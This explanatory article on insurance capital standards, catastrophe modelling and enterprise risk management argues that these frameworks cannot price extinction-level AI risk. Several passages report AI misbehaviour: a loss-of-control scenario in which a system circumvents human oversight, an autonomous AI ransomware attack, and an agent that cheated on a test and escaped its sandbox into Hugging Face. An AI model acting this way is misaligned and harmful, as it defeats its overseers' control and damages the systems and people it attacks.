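# Why corporate risk frameworks and insurance capital standards leave out extinction-level AI risk

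## What do insurers and companies measure when they plan for the worst?

A solvency capital requirement is the money that a regulator makes an insurer hold, beyond what it expects to pay out, to cover bad years. Enterprise risk management is a company's process for listing, rating, limiting and reporting the risks to its own objectives. Insurers use both, while most other large companies use only some form of enterprise risk management. Both are meant to help a firm survive rare, severe losses. Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could kill everyone, but neither practice normally accounts for that risk.

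### A loss distribution, row by row

Suppose an insurer covers houses along one stretch of coast. In most years it pays for burst pipes and kitchen fires. In a few years it pays for a storm, and very rarely for a storm that destroys a town. The firm's analysts can't know what next year's losses will be, but they can list the possible yearly totals and attach a probability to each. This list is called a loss distribution. Real ones have thousands of rows, but this example needs only six.

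| Total claims in the year | Chance of exactly this total | Chance of this total or more | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 80% | 100% | 1 year |
| $60 million | 15% | 20% | 5 years |
| $150 million | 4% | 5% | 20 years |
| $400 million | 0.4% | 1% | 100 years |
| $700 million | 0.4% | 0.6% | about 167 years |
| $1,500 million | 0.2% | 0.2% | 500 years |

The third column gives the annual exceedance probability, the chance that the year's claims reach or pass a given amount. Claims reach at least $150 million in 5% of years, which is the sum of the last four rows of the second column. Plotting the third column gives an exceedance curve. Underwriters use the curve to find the probability of a given amount or the amount for a given probability, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013). Insurers often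 draw one curve for the year's largest single event and another for the year's total, as in the table.

The return period is one divided by the exceedance probability. Verisk's *Summary EP table*, a documentation page for a commercial catastrophe-modelling product, lists a 5% exceedance probability, a 20-year return period and the 95th percentile of annual losses on one line because they all describe the same point on the curve.

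People often misread return periods. A 100-year loss has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, including the year after the last one. The Lloyd's Market Association compares it to rolling a hundred on a hundred-sided die. An insurer exposed to ten unrelated perils should therefore expect a 100-year loss from one of them about once a decade. Return-period losses for different perils also can't simply be added together. In the Association's worked example, the 100-year loss is about 11,000 for a set of California earthquakes and about 12,500 for a set of US hurricanes, but about 13,500 for the two sets combined, because both perils seldom cause extreme losses in the same year. A return period covers only the perils and regions included in the analysis, and the Association tells its readers to ask what is missing.

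Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount that the year's claims have a stated probability of not exceeding. Many insurance regulators set that probability at 99.5% over one year. At that level, the invented insurer's VaR is $700 million, because claims exceed $400 million in 0.6% of years, slightly more than the 0.5% allowed, and exceed $700 million in only 0.2%.

Tail value at risk, or TVaR, is the average loss in the worst stated share of years. The worst 0.5% of this insurer's years are made up of the 0.2% that cost $1,500 million and another 0.3% that cost $700 million. So:

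TVaR = (0.2% × 1,500 + 0.3% × 700) ÷ 0.5% = $1,020 million

For a smooth curve, the sum becomes an integral. If α is the share of worst years, TVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du, the average of all the VaRs from α outward into the tail. Boonen (2015), in *Solvency II Solvency Capital Requirement for life insurance companies*, gives this formula for expected shortfall, another name for TVaR.

If the storm that flattens a town, in the bottom row, cost $15 billion instead of $1.5 billion, VaR would stay at $700 million but TVaR would jump to $6,420 million. Boonen repeats the standard complaint that VaR takes no account of anything beyond its confidence level. Catastrophe losses don't follow a bell curve. If they did, the complaint would hardly matter, because at 99.5% VaR would lie 2.58 standard deviations above the average and TVaR 2.89, and either figure could be worked out from the other. Even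 in the original table, TVaR is 46% higher than VaR.

TVaR responds to the bottom row, but only to the number the analysts wrote there, which is the one they know least about. The Lloyd's Market Association likes TVaR because it varies less than VaR when a model has few extreme events to draw on, but concedes that TVaR depends on the tail, "where models will always be fairly weak".

### What the capital is for

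Multiplying each total in the table by its probability and adding the results gives an average annual loss of $38.4 million. That is roughly the break-even price of the insurer's whole book of policies, before expenses, and premiums have to cover it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents by authors from insurers, universities and AI companies, distinguishes reserves, which fund the claims an insurer expects, from capital, which absorbs shocks. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) gives capital the same purpose in *ICP 17 Capital Adequacy*, under which capital requirements are meant to ensure that insurers can absorb significant unexpected losses.

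Suppose the regulator wants the invented insurer to be able to pay for its 99.5% year, which would take $700 million. Premiums provide about $38 million of that, so the remaining $662 million or so must be capital. If claims then reach $400 million in a year, premiums pay the first $38 million and capital pays the other $362 million. Every householder is paid, but the insurer is left with about $300 million of capital, which is far too little for next year's test. To raise more, it can sell new shares, borrow, or sell itself to a larger insurer. The European capital rules assume that a firm can do this within about twelve months.

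Insurers hold capital to pay claims in a bad year and to remain sound enough afterward to attract new money. The second purpose depends entirely on people outside the firm: investors with savings, reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) still in business, and a regulator willing to wait.

Insured catastrophe losses in 2011 came to $110 billion, the second-highest total since the reinsurer Swiss Re began publishing figures in 1970, and fifteen events cost insurers more than $1 billion each. AIR Worldwide's *Taking A Comprehensive View of Catastrophe Risk Worldwide* (2012) reports that no company became insolvent and gives part of the credit to catastrophe models, which AIR sells. But 2011 was not a hard test of insurers' capital. AIR estimated that a year like it has a return period of only about 15 years, and insurers that hold enough capital for the worst year in two hundred ought to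 get through one.

### The risks a company lists

A company that isn't an insurer rarely has a loss distribution for the whole firm and relies instead on enterprise risk management. The best-known framework in the United States comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is sponsored by five accounting and finance associations. In broad terms, managers following COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) list the risks that could affect the company's strategy and objectives. They rate each by severity and rank it against the company's risk appetite, meaning how much risk the board is willing to take in pursuit of its goals. They then choose a response, which may be to set a limit, add a safeguard, pass the loss to someone else through insurance or a contract, or accept the risk. Finally, they look at the risks together as a portfolio and report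 to the board.

The losses that count in this process are losses to the firm. If a chemical plant leaks and kills its neighbours, the deaths appear in the risk register as lawsuits, fines, a closed site and a damaged reputation. Courts and regulators exist partly to turn harm to neighbours into a cost to the company, and the conversion depends on them. COSO also asks boards to check strategy against the company's mission and core values. A company could write the safety of outsiders into its mission, and harm to them would then count because their safety was one of the company's own objectives.

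### Several sizes of catastrophe

Insurers and people who worry about AI mean different things by "catastrophic risk", and they can talk to each other without noticing the difference.

In insurance, the threshold for a catastrophe can be very low. Property Claim Services, a unit of Verisk, gives an event in the United States a catastrophe serial number once insured property losses pass $25 million, provided it also affects a significant number of policyholders and insurers. In Japan the threshold is $2 billion. In Canada, for example, the serial numbers help insurers work out which events trigger reinsurance cover. The thresholds also vary for administrative reasons. ISO's *PCS to Provide Catastrophe Designations and Loss Estimates for Terrorist Acts* (2005) explains that when the unit began to number terrorist attacks, it chose $5 million because that was the figure in the federal terrorism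 insurance law.

Trout and colleagues use "catastrophic risk" in a broader insurance sense, for severe and usually improbable losses of about hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The invented insurer's year with $700 million in losses would qualify. Many people in AI policy, they note, use the phrase for much larger events, such as war, widespread infrastructure collapse, or a bioterrorist attack with mass casualties. Trout and colleagues call this "societal-scale risk" and, as a rule of thumb, place it above $50 billion.

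Researchers who study threats to civilisation set even higher thresholds. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a peer-reviewed survey of what could kill everyone, cites one proposal that a global catastrophe begins at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another that it begins when a tenth of the world's population dies. The $10 trillion figure is 400,000 times the $25 million threshold at which an American hailstorm receives a catastrophe serial number.

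The U.S. Code distinguishes three terms in definitions enacted in 2022, none of which contains a dollar figure. A "catastrophic incident" is a disaster with extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area. A "global catastrophic risk" is one that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. "Existential risk" means the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

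From here on, "extinction-level AI risk" means the chance that AI systems cause the death of all people, or a collapse so complete that no institution recovers. This is slightly broader than the U.S. Code's definition of existential risk, which covers only extinction. It is narrower than the usual academic definition, which ÓhÉigeartaigh traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. That definition also includes some dystopias where people and institutions survive but humanity permanently loses its chance of a good future.

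The extinction scenario that researchers discuss most is loss of control. Developers build a system that plans and strategises better than people do, but its goals do not quite match theirs. The system treats human oversight as an obstacle and gets around it. It then pursues its goals on a large scale, perhaps by remaking the environment, and people die because nothing in those goals protects them. In 2023, many leading technologists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Many research leaders think such an outcome highly unlikely, and ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the topic controversial. The difficulty for insurers and risk managers would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability.

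An extinction-level loss is unrecoverable, meaning that nobody is left afterwards to pay, claim, recapitalise or learn from it. The dollar size of a loss is a poor guide to whether it is unrecoverable. Trout and colleagues report that direct health-related losses from COVID-19 came to more than $10 trillion in the United States alone, which exceeds the proposed dollar threshold for a global catastrophe. No insurer could have covered that, but insurers, claimants, courts and treasuries all still existed afterwards, and people spent years arguing over who should bear which losses.

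The attacks of September 11, 2001 are an even clearer case of recovery, because the insurance market itself broke down and then started working again. Trout and colleagues put the total cost at some $150 billion in 2026 dollars. Insurers had never properly priced terrorism risk. After the attacks, they raised premiums and excluded terrorism from their policies. Because bank loans required the coverage, airliners stayed on the ground and large construction projects stopped. The federal government then promised to share future terrorism losses, and private insurers, which had survived their expensive mistake, came back to the market and were able to correct it.

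The Lloyd's Market Association closes its primer by explaining why a model's 10,000-year loss is not the worst case. It says that no model can give the worst case, because models stop calculating at some extreme point, and that the only sensible answer is "total loss". To an underwriter, a total loss means that every building on the books is gone and every policy pays out in full. The owners still file claims, a regulator steps in if the money runs short, and investors decide whether the coast is worth insuring again. VaR, TVaR, solvency capital and the company risk register all rest on the assumption that someone will be there to do these things, which would not be true after human extinction.

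## Why do capital standards stop at about one year in two hundred?

Since 2016, Solvency II, the European Union's capital regime for insurers, has required each insurer to hold enough capital to keep its chance of ruin in the coming year to no more than 0.5%, or one in 200. Regulators elsewhere use other measures and levels. The strictest level in the table below, one year in a thousand, applies to banks.

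### The standards side by side

| Standard | Measure | Level | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II (EU insurers) | VaR | 99.5% | One year |
| Insurance Capital Standard (large international insurance groups) | VaR | 99.5% | One year |
| Swiss Solvency Test | TVaR | Usually given as 99% | One year |
| US risk-based capital | A charge for each risk, combined by formula | No target failure rate | None |
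| EU bank rules of 2006, credit and operational risk | VaR | 99.9% | One year |
| EU bank rules of 2006, market risk | Three times VaR | 99% | Ten days |

Article 101 of the Solvency II directive, reproduced on the EU insurance authority EIOPA's page *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets the requirement equal to the one-year 99.5% VaR of an insurer's "basic own funds", which are roughly what the insurer owns minus what it owes. The calculation therefore includes falling share prices and reinsurers that fail to pay, as well as large claims. It covers "all quantifiable risks", including losses from fraud or failed computer systems, but the article excludes strategic decisions and damage to reputation from operational risk. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026) revises the detailed formulas for equity risk, securitisations and many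 other areas, but the 99.5% target is set in the directive itself.

The IAIS (2024) adopted the Insurance Capital Standard to give supervisors of large cross-border groups a common language. According to *The Standard Formula* (2025), a guide by the law firm Skadden, the standard has the same target as Solvency II.

FINMA (2008), a circular from the Swiss financial regulator, bases the Swiss test on expected shortfall, another name for TVaR. The test's 99% level is not necessarily laxer than Solvency II's 99.5%, because the two use different measures. For the invented coastal insurer in the previous section, the worst 1% of years consists of the 0.2% that cost $1,500 million, the 0.4% that cost $700 million and the 0.4% that cost $400 million. The average is $740 million, slightly more than the Solvency II figure of $700 million.

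US regulators assign a capital charge to each kind of risk and combine the charges. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment report* (2007) notes that the US system was not designed to keep failures below a chosen percentage of companies. A later US charge for hurricane and earthquake is usually described as the modelled 1-in-100-year loss. It sets a return period for those two perils but does not specify the company's overall chance of failure.

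Rating agencies expect insurers to hold more capital for a higher rating. On the Standard & Poor's scale that the Commission described in 2007, an insurer holding 100% to 125% of the minimum economic capital had "good" capital, which corresponded to a BBB rating. An A rating required 125% to 150%, and capital below 100% was labelled "vulnerable".

The bank rules used a 99.9% confidence level for losses from bad loans and operational failures, and the usual justification was financial stability. They measured market losses on a bank's trading book over ten days because banks generally hold those positions for a short time.

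### Where 99.5% came from

European rules used to set insurers' required capital at fixed percentages. *Developing a New Insurance Solvency Regime in the European Union* (O'Brien, 2006) describes rules from the 1970s under which a non-life insurer needed capital of roughly 16% to 18% of its claims or 23% to 26% of its premiums, whichever was greater. A life insurer needed about 4% of its liabilities. The rules largely ignored what the firm insured and how it invested. They also gave insurers a reason to underestimate their liabilities, since a lower estimate reduced the capital they needed.

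Britain changed its rules before the rest of the EU. Equitable Life, the fourth-largest British life insurer in 1997, came close to collapse after selling policies with guaranteed annuity options that it gave no value in its accounts. At the end of 2004 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK regulator, introduced a requirement for non-life insurers that multiplied premiums and provisions by factors that rose with the riskiness of the business. For private motor insurance, the factors were 10% for premiums and 9% for provisions; for space and satellites, they were 32% and 14%. O'Brien reports that the consultants Watson Wyatt did the actuarial work, and that the target was 99.5% confidence of surviving one year, broadly equivalent to a BBB credit rating.

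The FSA also told all insurers to assess their own capital needs at the same 99.5% level. It said this was for consistency between firms, in an announcement carried by Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Publishes Capital Requirements For Insurers* (2004). An insurer could still use a higher standard for its own management.

BBB is the lowest investment-grade rating, which marks a company as reasonably safe to lend to. So the benchmark for 99.5% came from how often sound companies fail, not from a study of how bad storms or stock markets can get. The Commission made the same link, citing a 2002 report by the accounting firm KPMG.

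The 0.5% failure rate first appeared in Brussels as a "working hypothesis" in a consultation document of July 2005. Insurers in 24 countries then calculated how much capital it would require them to hold. The new requirement was one to three times the old one for life insurers and 2.5 to 4.5 times for non-life insurers. Changes in how firms valued their assets and liabilities offset much of the increase. The industry as a whole already held enough capital, although some small non-life firms might have to raise more.

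Commission officials scored the 0.5% level alongside a stricter and a looser one. The stricter level scored zero for international competitiveness, and the looser one scored zero for effectiveness in protecting policyholders. The 0.5% level scored at least one plus on every measure, and officials kept it as a balance between the two aims. However, the trial had tested only that level, so officials relied on judgement to reject the alternatives. O'Brien wrote at the time that it would be useful to research whether 0.5% and one year were the best choices.

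In the directive's preamble (European Union, 2014), the legislators wrote that insurers should hold enough capital that "ruin occurs no more often than once in every 200 cases". They wanted to promote good risk management and bring regulation into line with what the industry already did.

Habit was also one reason VaR was chosen over TVaR, although O'Brien points out that VaR can penalise an insurer for spreading its risks. For example, if two unrelated policies each have a 0.4% chance of costing $100 million, each has a 99.5% VaR of zero on its own, because the chance of a loss is below one in 200. Together they have about a 0.8% chance of at least one loss, so their combined VaR is $100 million.

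Commission officials conceded that TVaR was excellent in theory. But most insurers and banks already used VaR, and switching would have cost money. The officials also thought TVaR was hard to implement properly and prone to modelling error. As a compromise, they let insurers with their own approved models use another measure. Faiz and Cadoni note in *The Calibration Standards* that these insurers may also choose a different period, provided policyholders get equivalent protection.

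### Why the period is one year

Insurers calculate the requirement on the assumption that they will stay in business. They recalculate it at least once a year and whenever their risks change significantly. Supervisors start to intervene when an insurer's capital falls below the requirement. An insurer loses its licence if its capital falls below a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement, and it cannot quickly restore it.

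The rules allow an insurer one year to repair its finances. Munroe, Zehnwirth and Goldenberg (2018) explain in *Solvency capital requirement and the claims development result* that, at the end of a 1-in-200 year, the insurer must have enough money left either to continue or to transfer its liabilities to another company, so it needs more than the amount required to pay that year's claims.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay $100 million this year and $80 million next year on policies it has already sold. In a 1-in-200 year, this year's claims rise to $150 million, so the insurer needs $50 million of capital to pay the excess. Its actuaries also conclude from the bad year that their estimates were too low, and raise next year's to $90 million. A company taking over the claims would also want a larger margin for its own risk, say $2 million more. Munroe and colleagues argue that the capital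 must cover all three increases, a total of $62 million. With only $50 million, the insurer could pay this year's claims but would have too little left to persuade anyone to take over next year's.

Policies often last far longer than a year. If an insurer has a 0.5% chance of failing each year, and the years are independent, it has a 4.9% chance of failing within ten years and an 18% chance within forty. The British rules let an insurer choose a longer period with a lower confidence level, and slides from Watson Wyatt describe the matching failure probability as "appropriately higher". On this arithmetic, 95.1% confidence over ten years is the same standard as 99.5% over one, so a longer period doesn't by itself make the test tougher.

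Restoring an insurer's capital within a year depends on others having money to provide. Heath, Campbell and colleagues (2009), in *What is a 1-in-200?*, a paper for a British actuaries' conference, observe that capital has often flowed into insurance after a major disaster, but not always. They wrote during the banking crisis, when rating agencies had downgraded many reinsurers. Reinsurers may be most likely to fail after a catastrophe, when insurers most need them to pay. Claims can also rise just as investments lose value, so a firm may have to look for new capital when potential investors have lost money too.

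### What "1-in-200" means

Heath and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "1-in-200".

Some people take "one in two hundred" to mean that an insurer should be able to withstand 199 of the next 200 years. Nobody can check such a claim against experience, because the world changes too much. In 1809 Napoleon was taking the last holdings of the Teutonic Knights at Bad Mergentheim, and the first aeroplane flight was about a century away. An expert in 1809 could not have listed the attack on the World Trade Center as a possible loss.

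Others take the figure to mean that one of 200 equally well-capitalised insurers will fail in the coming year. Heath and colleagues object that this ignores shocks that hit a whole market. If 1,000 insurers each have a 0.5% chance of failing, and they fail for unrelated reasons, about five fail in a typical year and the survivors can take on their customers. If they all own the same shares and insure the same coast, there may be no failures for two centuries and then 1,000 at once. The average is five failures a year in both cases, and every insurer meets the 99.5% standard.

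Heath and colleagues prefer to interpret the standard as a probability, meaning that a company should have a 199-in-200 chance of surviving the next year, given the current economy, regulations and supply of capital. This interpretation allows for shocks that hit many companies at once, but someone still has to estimate the probability.

There is little data for estimating a 1-in-200 loss. In 2009 an underwriting syndicate at Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had at best 16 years of its own figures. The chance of a 1-in-200 loss in any 16 years is 7.7%, so most syndicates would have no such loss in their figures. Even ordinary variation is hard to measure. Heath and colleagues consider a class of business whose claims average 50% of premiums, with a true standard deviation of 50%. Over 16 years of unchanging conditions, they find, an actuary would observe a standard deviation between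 40% and 60% only one time in three, and would be just as likely to observe one below 30% or above 70%.

The estimates vary this much because insurance claims are skewed, with many mild years and a few terrible ones. If claims followed a bell curve, 16 years of data would put the estimated standard deviation between 40% and 60% about 73% of the time. An actuary who sets capital as a fixed multiple of the observed standard deviation would require more than twice as much at 70% as at 30%, for identical business.

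Real businesses also change over 16 years, and actuaries have to choose which events to count. Heath and colleagues mention that managers might tell an actuary to leave out the World Trade Center losses because such a thing "can never happen again". Adding market events from before a firm's own records could double or triple the extreme loss in the model. They call such models at least as much art as science, and warn that firms may put more trust in a more elaborate model even if it is no more accurate.

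Some of this disagreement shows up in the results. The consultancy Towers Watson surveyed life insurers that had applied to use their own Solvency II models. According to Actuarial Post's *Solvency II risk calibrations survey shows Life position*, the extreme rise they assumed in the extra yield on a ten-year, A-rated bond ranged from 1.1% to 3.6%. The survey also found a wide range of assumptions about lifespans, but insurers can have good reasons to differ there because they have different customers. Such reasons are harder to find for a bond that any of them could buy.

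Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, argues that the 1-in-200 figure is not a scientific measurement. Many firms have only about 15 years of archived data, because they merged and replaced their computer systems in the late 1990s. Analysts fit a curve to these ordinary years and extend it to rarer events, which assumes that disasters follow the same formula as small variations.

Frezal gives the example of a stock market crash. A 50% fall in a year might start a run that takes the loss to 80%, which would put a bump in the far tail. Or exchanges might suspend trading and central banks inject money, so that losses never exceed 50%. Data from ordinary years is consistent with both possibilities. Since nobody can observe enough 200-year periods to choose between them, Frezal concludes that no observation could prove the figure wrong. In his view it rests on conventions and negotiation.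 He wants analysts to publish their margins of error, and regulators to watch for dangers that the formula doesn't cover.

Frezal's argument goes too far in places. For storms and earthquakes, insurers use catastrophe models that simulate physical events, so they don't rely only on a curve fitted to past claims. Supervisors can also test the one-in-200 figure by pooling data across companies. If 3,000 insurers each had a 0.5% chance of failing in a given year, about 15 would fail in an average year, and 100 failures a year for a decade would be strong evidence that the figure was wrong. The test would be rough, since some insurers hold more capital than the minimum and supervisors step in before many failures happen. But Frezal is right about losses that would make all the insurers fail together. The test would miss these because the record would show no such failures until the year they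 happened.

### The case for stopping there

Much of Frezal's criticism is aimed at people who present the figure as science. The officials who chose it claimed less. They assumed that no supervisory regime could prevent every failure, so the confidence level had to be below 100%. The directive offers policyholders "reasonable assurance" of payment. A standard that allows ruin in one case out of 200 does not describe the worst case.

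Capital costs money, and customers pay for much of it. At the 99.5% level, the hypothetical coastal insurer needs about $662 million of capital. At the 99.9% level used for banks, it would need about $1,462 million, enough to survive the year with $1,500 million in claims. If investors want 6% a year more than they could earn on safe bonds, the extra $800 million would cost $48 million a year, more than the $38.4 million the insurer expects to pay in claims on its whole book.

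The extra capital pays out only when the worst storm hits, one year in 500, so on average it adds $1.6 million a year to what householders receive. Before expenses, premiums would rise from about $78 million to $126 million. Many householders would refuse to pay that, and some would go without insurance. Reinsurance might cover the worst storm more cheaply, but some company would still have to hold capital against it.

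Even a 99.5% standard would have strained some firms. According to a study by the consultancy Tillinghast, described in Insurance Day's *One in five UK insurers would fail FSA proposal*, almost a fifth of UK general insurers would have failed the FSA's proposed requirement. They would have had to raise capital or turn customers away.

The case for the standard also treats policyholders as a group. FINMA's *The Swiss Solvency Test* (2018) describes the regulator's protection as "collective and not individual". When one insurer fails and hundreds survive, most policyholders are safe, and spending far more to protect the remaining few might leave the group worse off.

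A conventional level can also be useful without being exact, because applying it to every firm lets supervisors compare firms and challenge those whose estimates look too optimistic. British general insurers assessed their own needs at £14 billion in the first round of reviews, and the FSA added £1.8 billion, according to Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Industry ICA reviews impress regulator*. The requirement also gives supervisors early warning. An insurer that falls below its Solvency II requirement usually still has money, so the supervisor can order it to fix its finances before the money runs out. This only works if the requirement responds to changes in the firm's own business, such as new policies on the same stretch of coast. A requirement based on the worst loss anyone could imagine would put every insurer in breach immediately, and supervisors could no longer tell which ones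 were in trouble.

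## How do catastrophe models decide what can happen?

An insurer on a hurricane coast can't work out its 1-in-200 loss from 15 or 20 years of its own claims, so it uses a catastrophe model. This is a computer program that simulates many thousands of possible disasters and calculates what each would cost under the insurer's current policies. A disaster that isn't in the program adds nothing to the result unless the insurer's managers add an allowance for it.

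### Hurricane Andrew

Until the 1990s most insurers had no such program. They estimated their worst possible hurricane loss from past claims or with rules of thumb based on premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). Hurricane Hugo cost them $4 billion in 1989, and an interviewee in the trade magazine Insurance & Technology recalled that people had somehow settled on $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost.

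Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on August 24, 1992, five years after AIR Worldwide released its first hurricane model. Churney and Ma write that within hours of landfall the firm estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney, who worked at AIR, told Business Insurance (2012) that clients' reactions ranged from "skepticism to outrage". Insured losses came to $15.5 billion, so the estimate was 16% too low. The industry had assumed a maximum loss of less than half the actual amount.

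AIR counts eleven insurers that became insolvent. Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) counted twelve and put their unpaid claims at $400 million. State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, lost $4 billion and survived only because its parent company provided emergency capital.

Three months after Hurricane Andrew, Clark (1992), a pioneer of hurricane modelling at AIR, argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the storm was "far from" the worst insurers should expect. Insurers had mistaken the worst loss they remembered for the worst loss possible. Models could include storms that had not happened yet, and over the following years insurers, reinsurers, rating agencies and regulators adopted them. The 1994 Northridge earthquake had a similar effect in California, according to a primer from the association of US state insurance regulators (NAIC,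 2024). The primer adds that averaging past claims just after a great hurricane may instead overstate future losses.

### From a storm to a claim

A very small catastrophe model could have produced the earlier table of the invented coastal insurer's total yearly losses and their probabilities.

Modellers begin with a catalogue of simulated events, each with a strength, a path and an annual rate, which is the average number of times it should happen per year. They draw on weather records, geology and geography, and include storms that nobody has seen. Verisk (2026), the company that now owns AIR, says it first pushes the bounds of what is physically possible and then refines the results toward what is probable. Its catalogue holds 100,000 simulated years, which are alternative versions of a year in roughly today's climate, not a prediction of the next 100,000. Financial Protection Forum's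 *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) likewise says such models are "not tools to forecast the future".

The program then estimates how intense each event would be at every insured address, such as the gust speed or flood depth. Engineers supply curves that convert intensity into damage. A curve might show that a gust of a given speed does damage worth 25% of the cost of rebuilding a wooden house of a certain age. Similar houses can suffer very different damage in the same wind, so modellers add a spread around the average, which Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* calls "secondary uncertainty". If an insurer has not recorded a building's age or construction, the program fills in a typical value for the area.

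Finally, the program applies the terms of each policy. Suppose the coastal insurer covers 7,400 houses that would each cost $300,000 to rebuild. Under every policy the owner pays the first $10,000 of damage, and the insurer pays no more than $200,000. The catalogue has five storms, and at most one of them strikes in any year. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic short, that every house a storm hits suffers the average damage.

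| Storm | Chance per year | Houses hit | Damage to each | Cost of repairs | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 2,000 | 10% | $60 million | $40 million |
| B | 4% | 2,000 | 25% | $150 million | $130 million |
| C | 0.4% | 4,000 | 35% | $420 million | $380 million |
| D | 0.4% | 4,000 | 60% | $720 million | $680 million |
| E | 0.2% | 7,400 | 100% | $2,220 million | $1,480 million |

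Storm D does $180,000 of damage to each of 4,000 houses. The owners pay $10,000 each, and the insurer pays the remaining $170,000 per house, or $680 million in total. Storm E destroys all 7,400 insured houses. The insurer pays its $200,000 limit on each, or $1.48 billion in total, and the owners bear the remaining $740 million.

To draw the exceedance curve, an analyst ranks the storms by insured loss and adds up their chances, starting with the largest loss. Krebs (2016) describes this procedure for insurers' models in general. The chance of losing at least $1,480 million is 0.2%. The chance of losing at least $680 million is 0.2% plus 0.4%, or 0.6%. The chance is 1% for $380 million, 5% for $130 million and 20% for $40 million. The 1-in-200 loss, with a chance of 0.5%, is therefore the $680 million from storm D. Adding the $20 million that the insurer pays every year for burst pipes and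 kitchen fires gives the original loss table, including its 99.5% value at risk of $700 million.

If storms struck independently, so that two could hit in one year, the chance of at least one storm would be about 19% instead of 20%, and storm E's chance would still be 0.2%. Real models simulate whole years, and analysts count years instead of adding probabilities. In a catalogue of 100,000 simulated years, the 1-in-200 loss is the loss in the 500th worst year. Using this method, Verisk estimates the world's insured property losses from natural catastrophes at $171 billion in an average year, $477 billion in the 1-in-100 year and $606 billion in the 1-in-250 year. An event with an annual chance of one in a million has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a 100,000-year catalogue.

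Two models can give very different answers for the same houses, and NAIC notes that many insurers adjust the results or combine several models.

### Losses that the models missed

Later disasters exposed gaps in the models and in official assessments. In 2005 Hurricane Katrina broke the levees around New Orleans, and the hurricane models of the time, built mainly around wind, did not represent the flood that followed. In 2011 an earthquake of magnitude 9 struck off north-eastern Japan, on a stretch of fault where official assessments had allowed only for smaller ones. That year, floods in Thailand also swamped industrial estates for which insurers had no commercial flood model. Manufacturers in other countries then claimed for lost production because their parts had stopped arriving.

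Modellers have since filled many of these gaps. Verisk reports that its models cover the kinds of event behind 94% of the world's insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025, or 97% including other firms' models on its platform. It expects that modelling the rest would raise its loss figures only slightly. But the 94% counts only losses that happened in those ten years, so it would have been just as high if the models had omitted a much larger peril that did not strike in that time.

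A disaster also raises the price of repairs, because thousands of owners want roofers in the same month. Verisk says labour shortages and rebuilding delays have added 20% to 30% or more to losses after large catastrophes. Its models now add 23% to the cost of a 100-year hurricane in the United States, but only 13% to the average annual hurricane loss, since larger storms cause worse shortages.

Lloyd's of London handles the remaining gaps partly through its *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, under which underwriting syndicates fill in a questionnaire on how complete their models are. Syndicates also rerun their capital models with larger catastrophe losses to see how an error in the catastrophe figures would affect the firm.

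### Cyber and AI scenarios

Geography matters less for cyber attacks. Modellers look instead for technology that many policyholders share, since the failure of one cloud provider could interrupt thousands of businesses at once. The modelling firm CyberCube builds each event from an attacker, a method, a shared point of failure and the resulting losses.

The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and CyberCube estimated in 2019 that a long outage at a major cloud provider could cost insurers in the US market $14.3 billion, and a large-scale loss of data more than $22 billion (Insurance Journal, 2019). In 2023 Guy Carpenter estimated worldwide losses of $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion for a 1-in-200-year event and $5.5 billion to $24.4 billion for a 1-in-50-year event (Carrier Management, 2023). The highest 1-in-50 estimate was therefore larger than the lowest 1-in-200 estimate. Cyber insurers collected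 about $14 billion in premiums worldwide at the time, so by these estimates a 1-in-200-year event would have cost them between one and two and a half years of premiums.

Policy wording changes these figures a great deal. CyberCube calculated in 2023 that strict limits on cover for widespread events could cut the 1-in-100 loss for US cyber insurers by up to 65%. The attack would do the same damage, but policyholders would bear more of the cost.

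In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tristan Fletcher, who runs an insurance start-up, told Insurance Times (2026) that AI could make losses "cluster rather than diversify" when many firms share the same software, and that past data becomes a weaker guide. CyberCube's *Cyber insurance in the age of Claude Mythos* gives the firm's current settings for a bad year: a 25% chance that the loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) rises 10 points above plan, a 10% chance that it rises 20 points, and a low-single-digit percentage chance that it rises 30. For a cyber insurer with $100 million in premiums, 30 points is $30 million in claims above plan.

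Assumptions about attackers become outdated quickly. Moody's, the rating agency, did not expect fully autonomous, self-adapting malware for another three to five years, according to Insurance Business' *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*. In July 2026 an AI agent ran a ransomware attack from end to end, choosing its own path through a network, stealing credentials, encrypting a database and demanding payment in bitcoin. The attack was close to what Moody's meant, though perhaps not quite the same.

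The ransomware case comes from *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 CyberCube paper by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum that sorts AI losses into six families. These are legal claims over how developers build AI, such as copyright suits; wrong information that a person acts on; wrong decisions that the AI carries out itself; physical harm; fraud and hacking with AI; and failures in the AI supply chain, such as the sudden withdrawal of a model. The third family already includes a small loss of control, classified as a "decision failure", in which an OpenAI agent trying to cheat on a test in July 2026 got out of its offline environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

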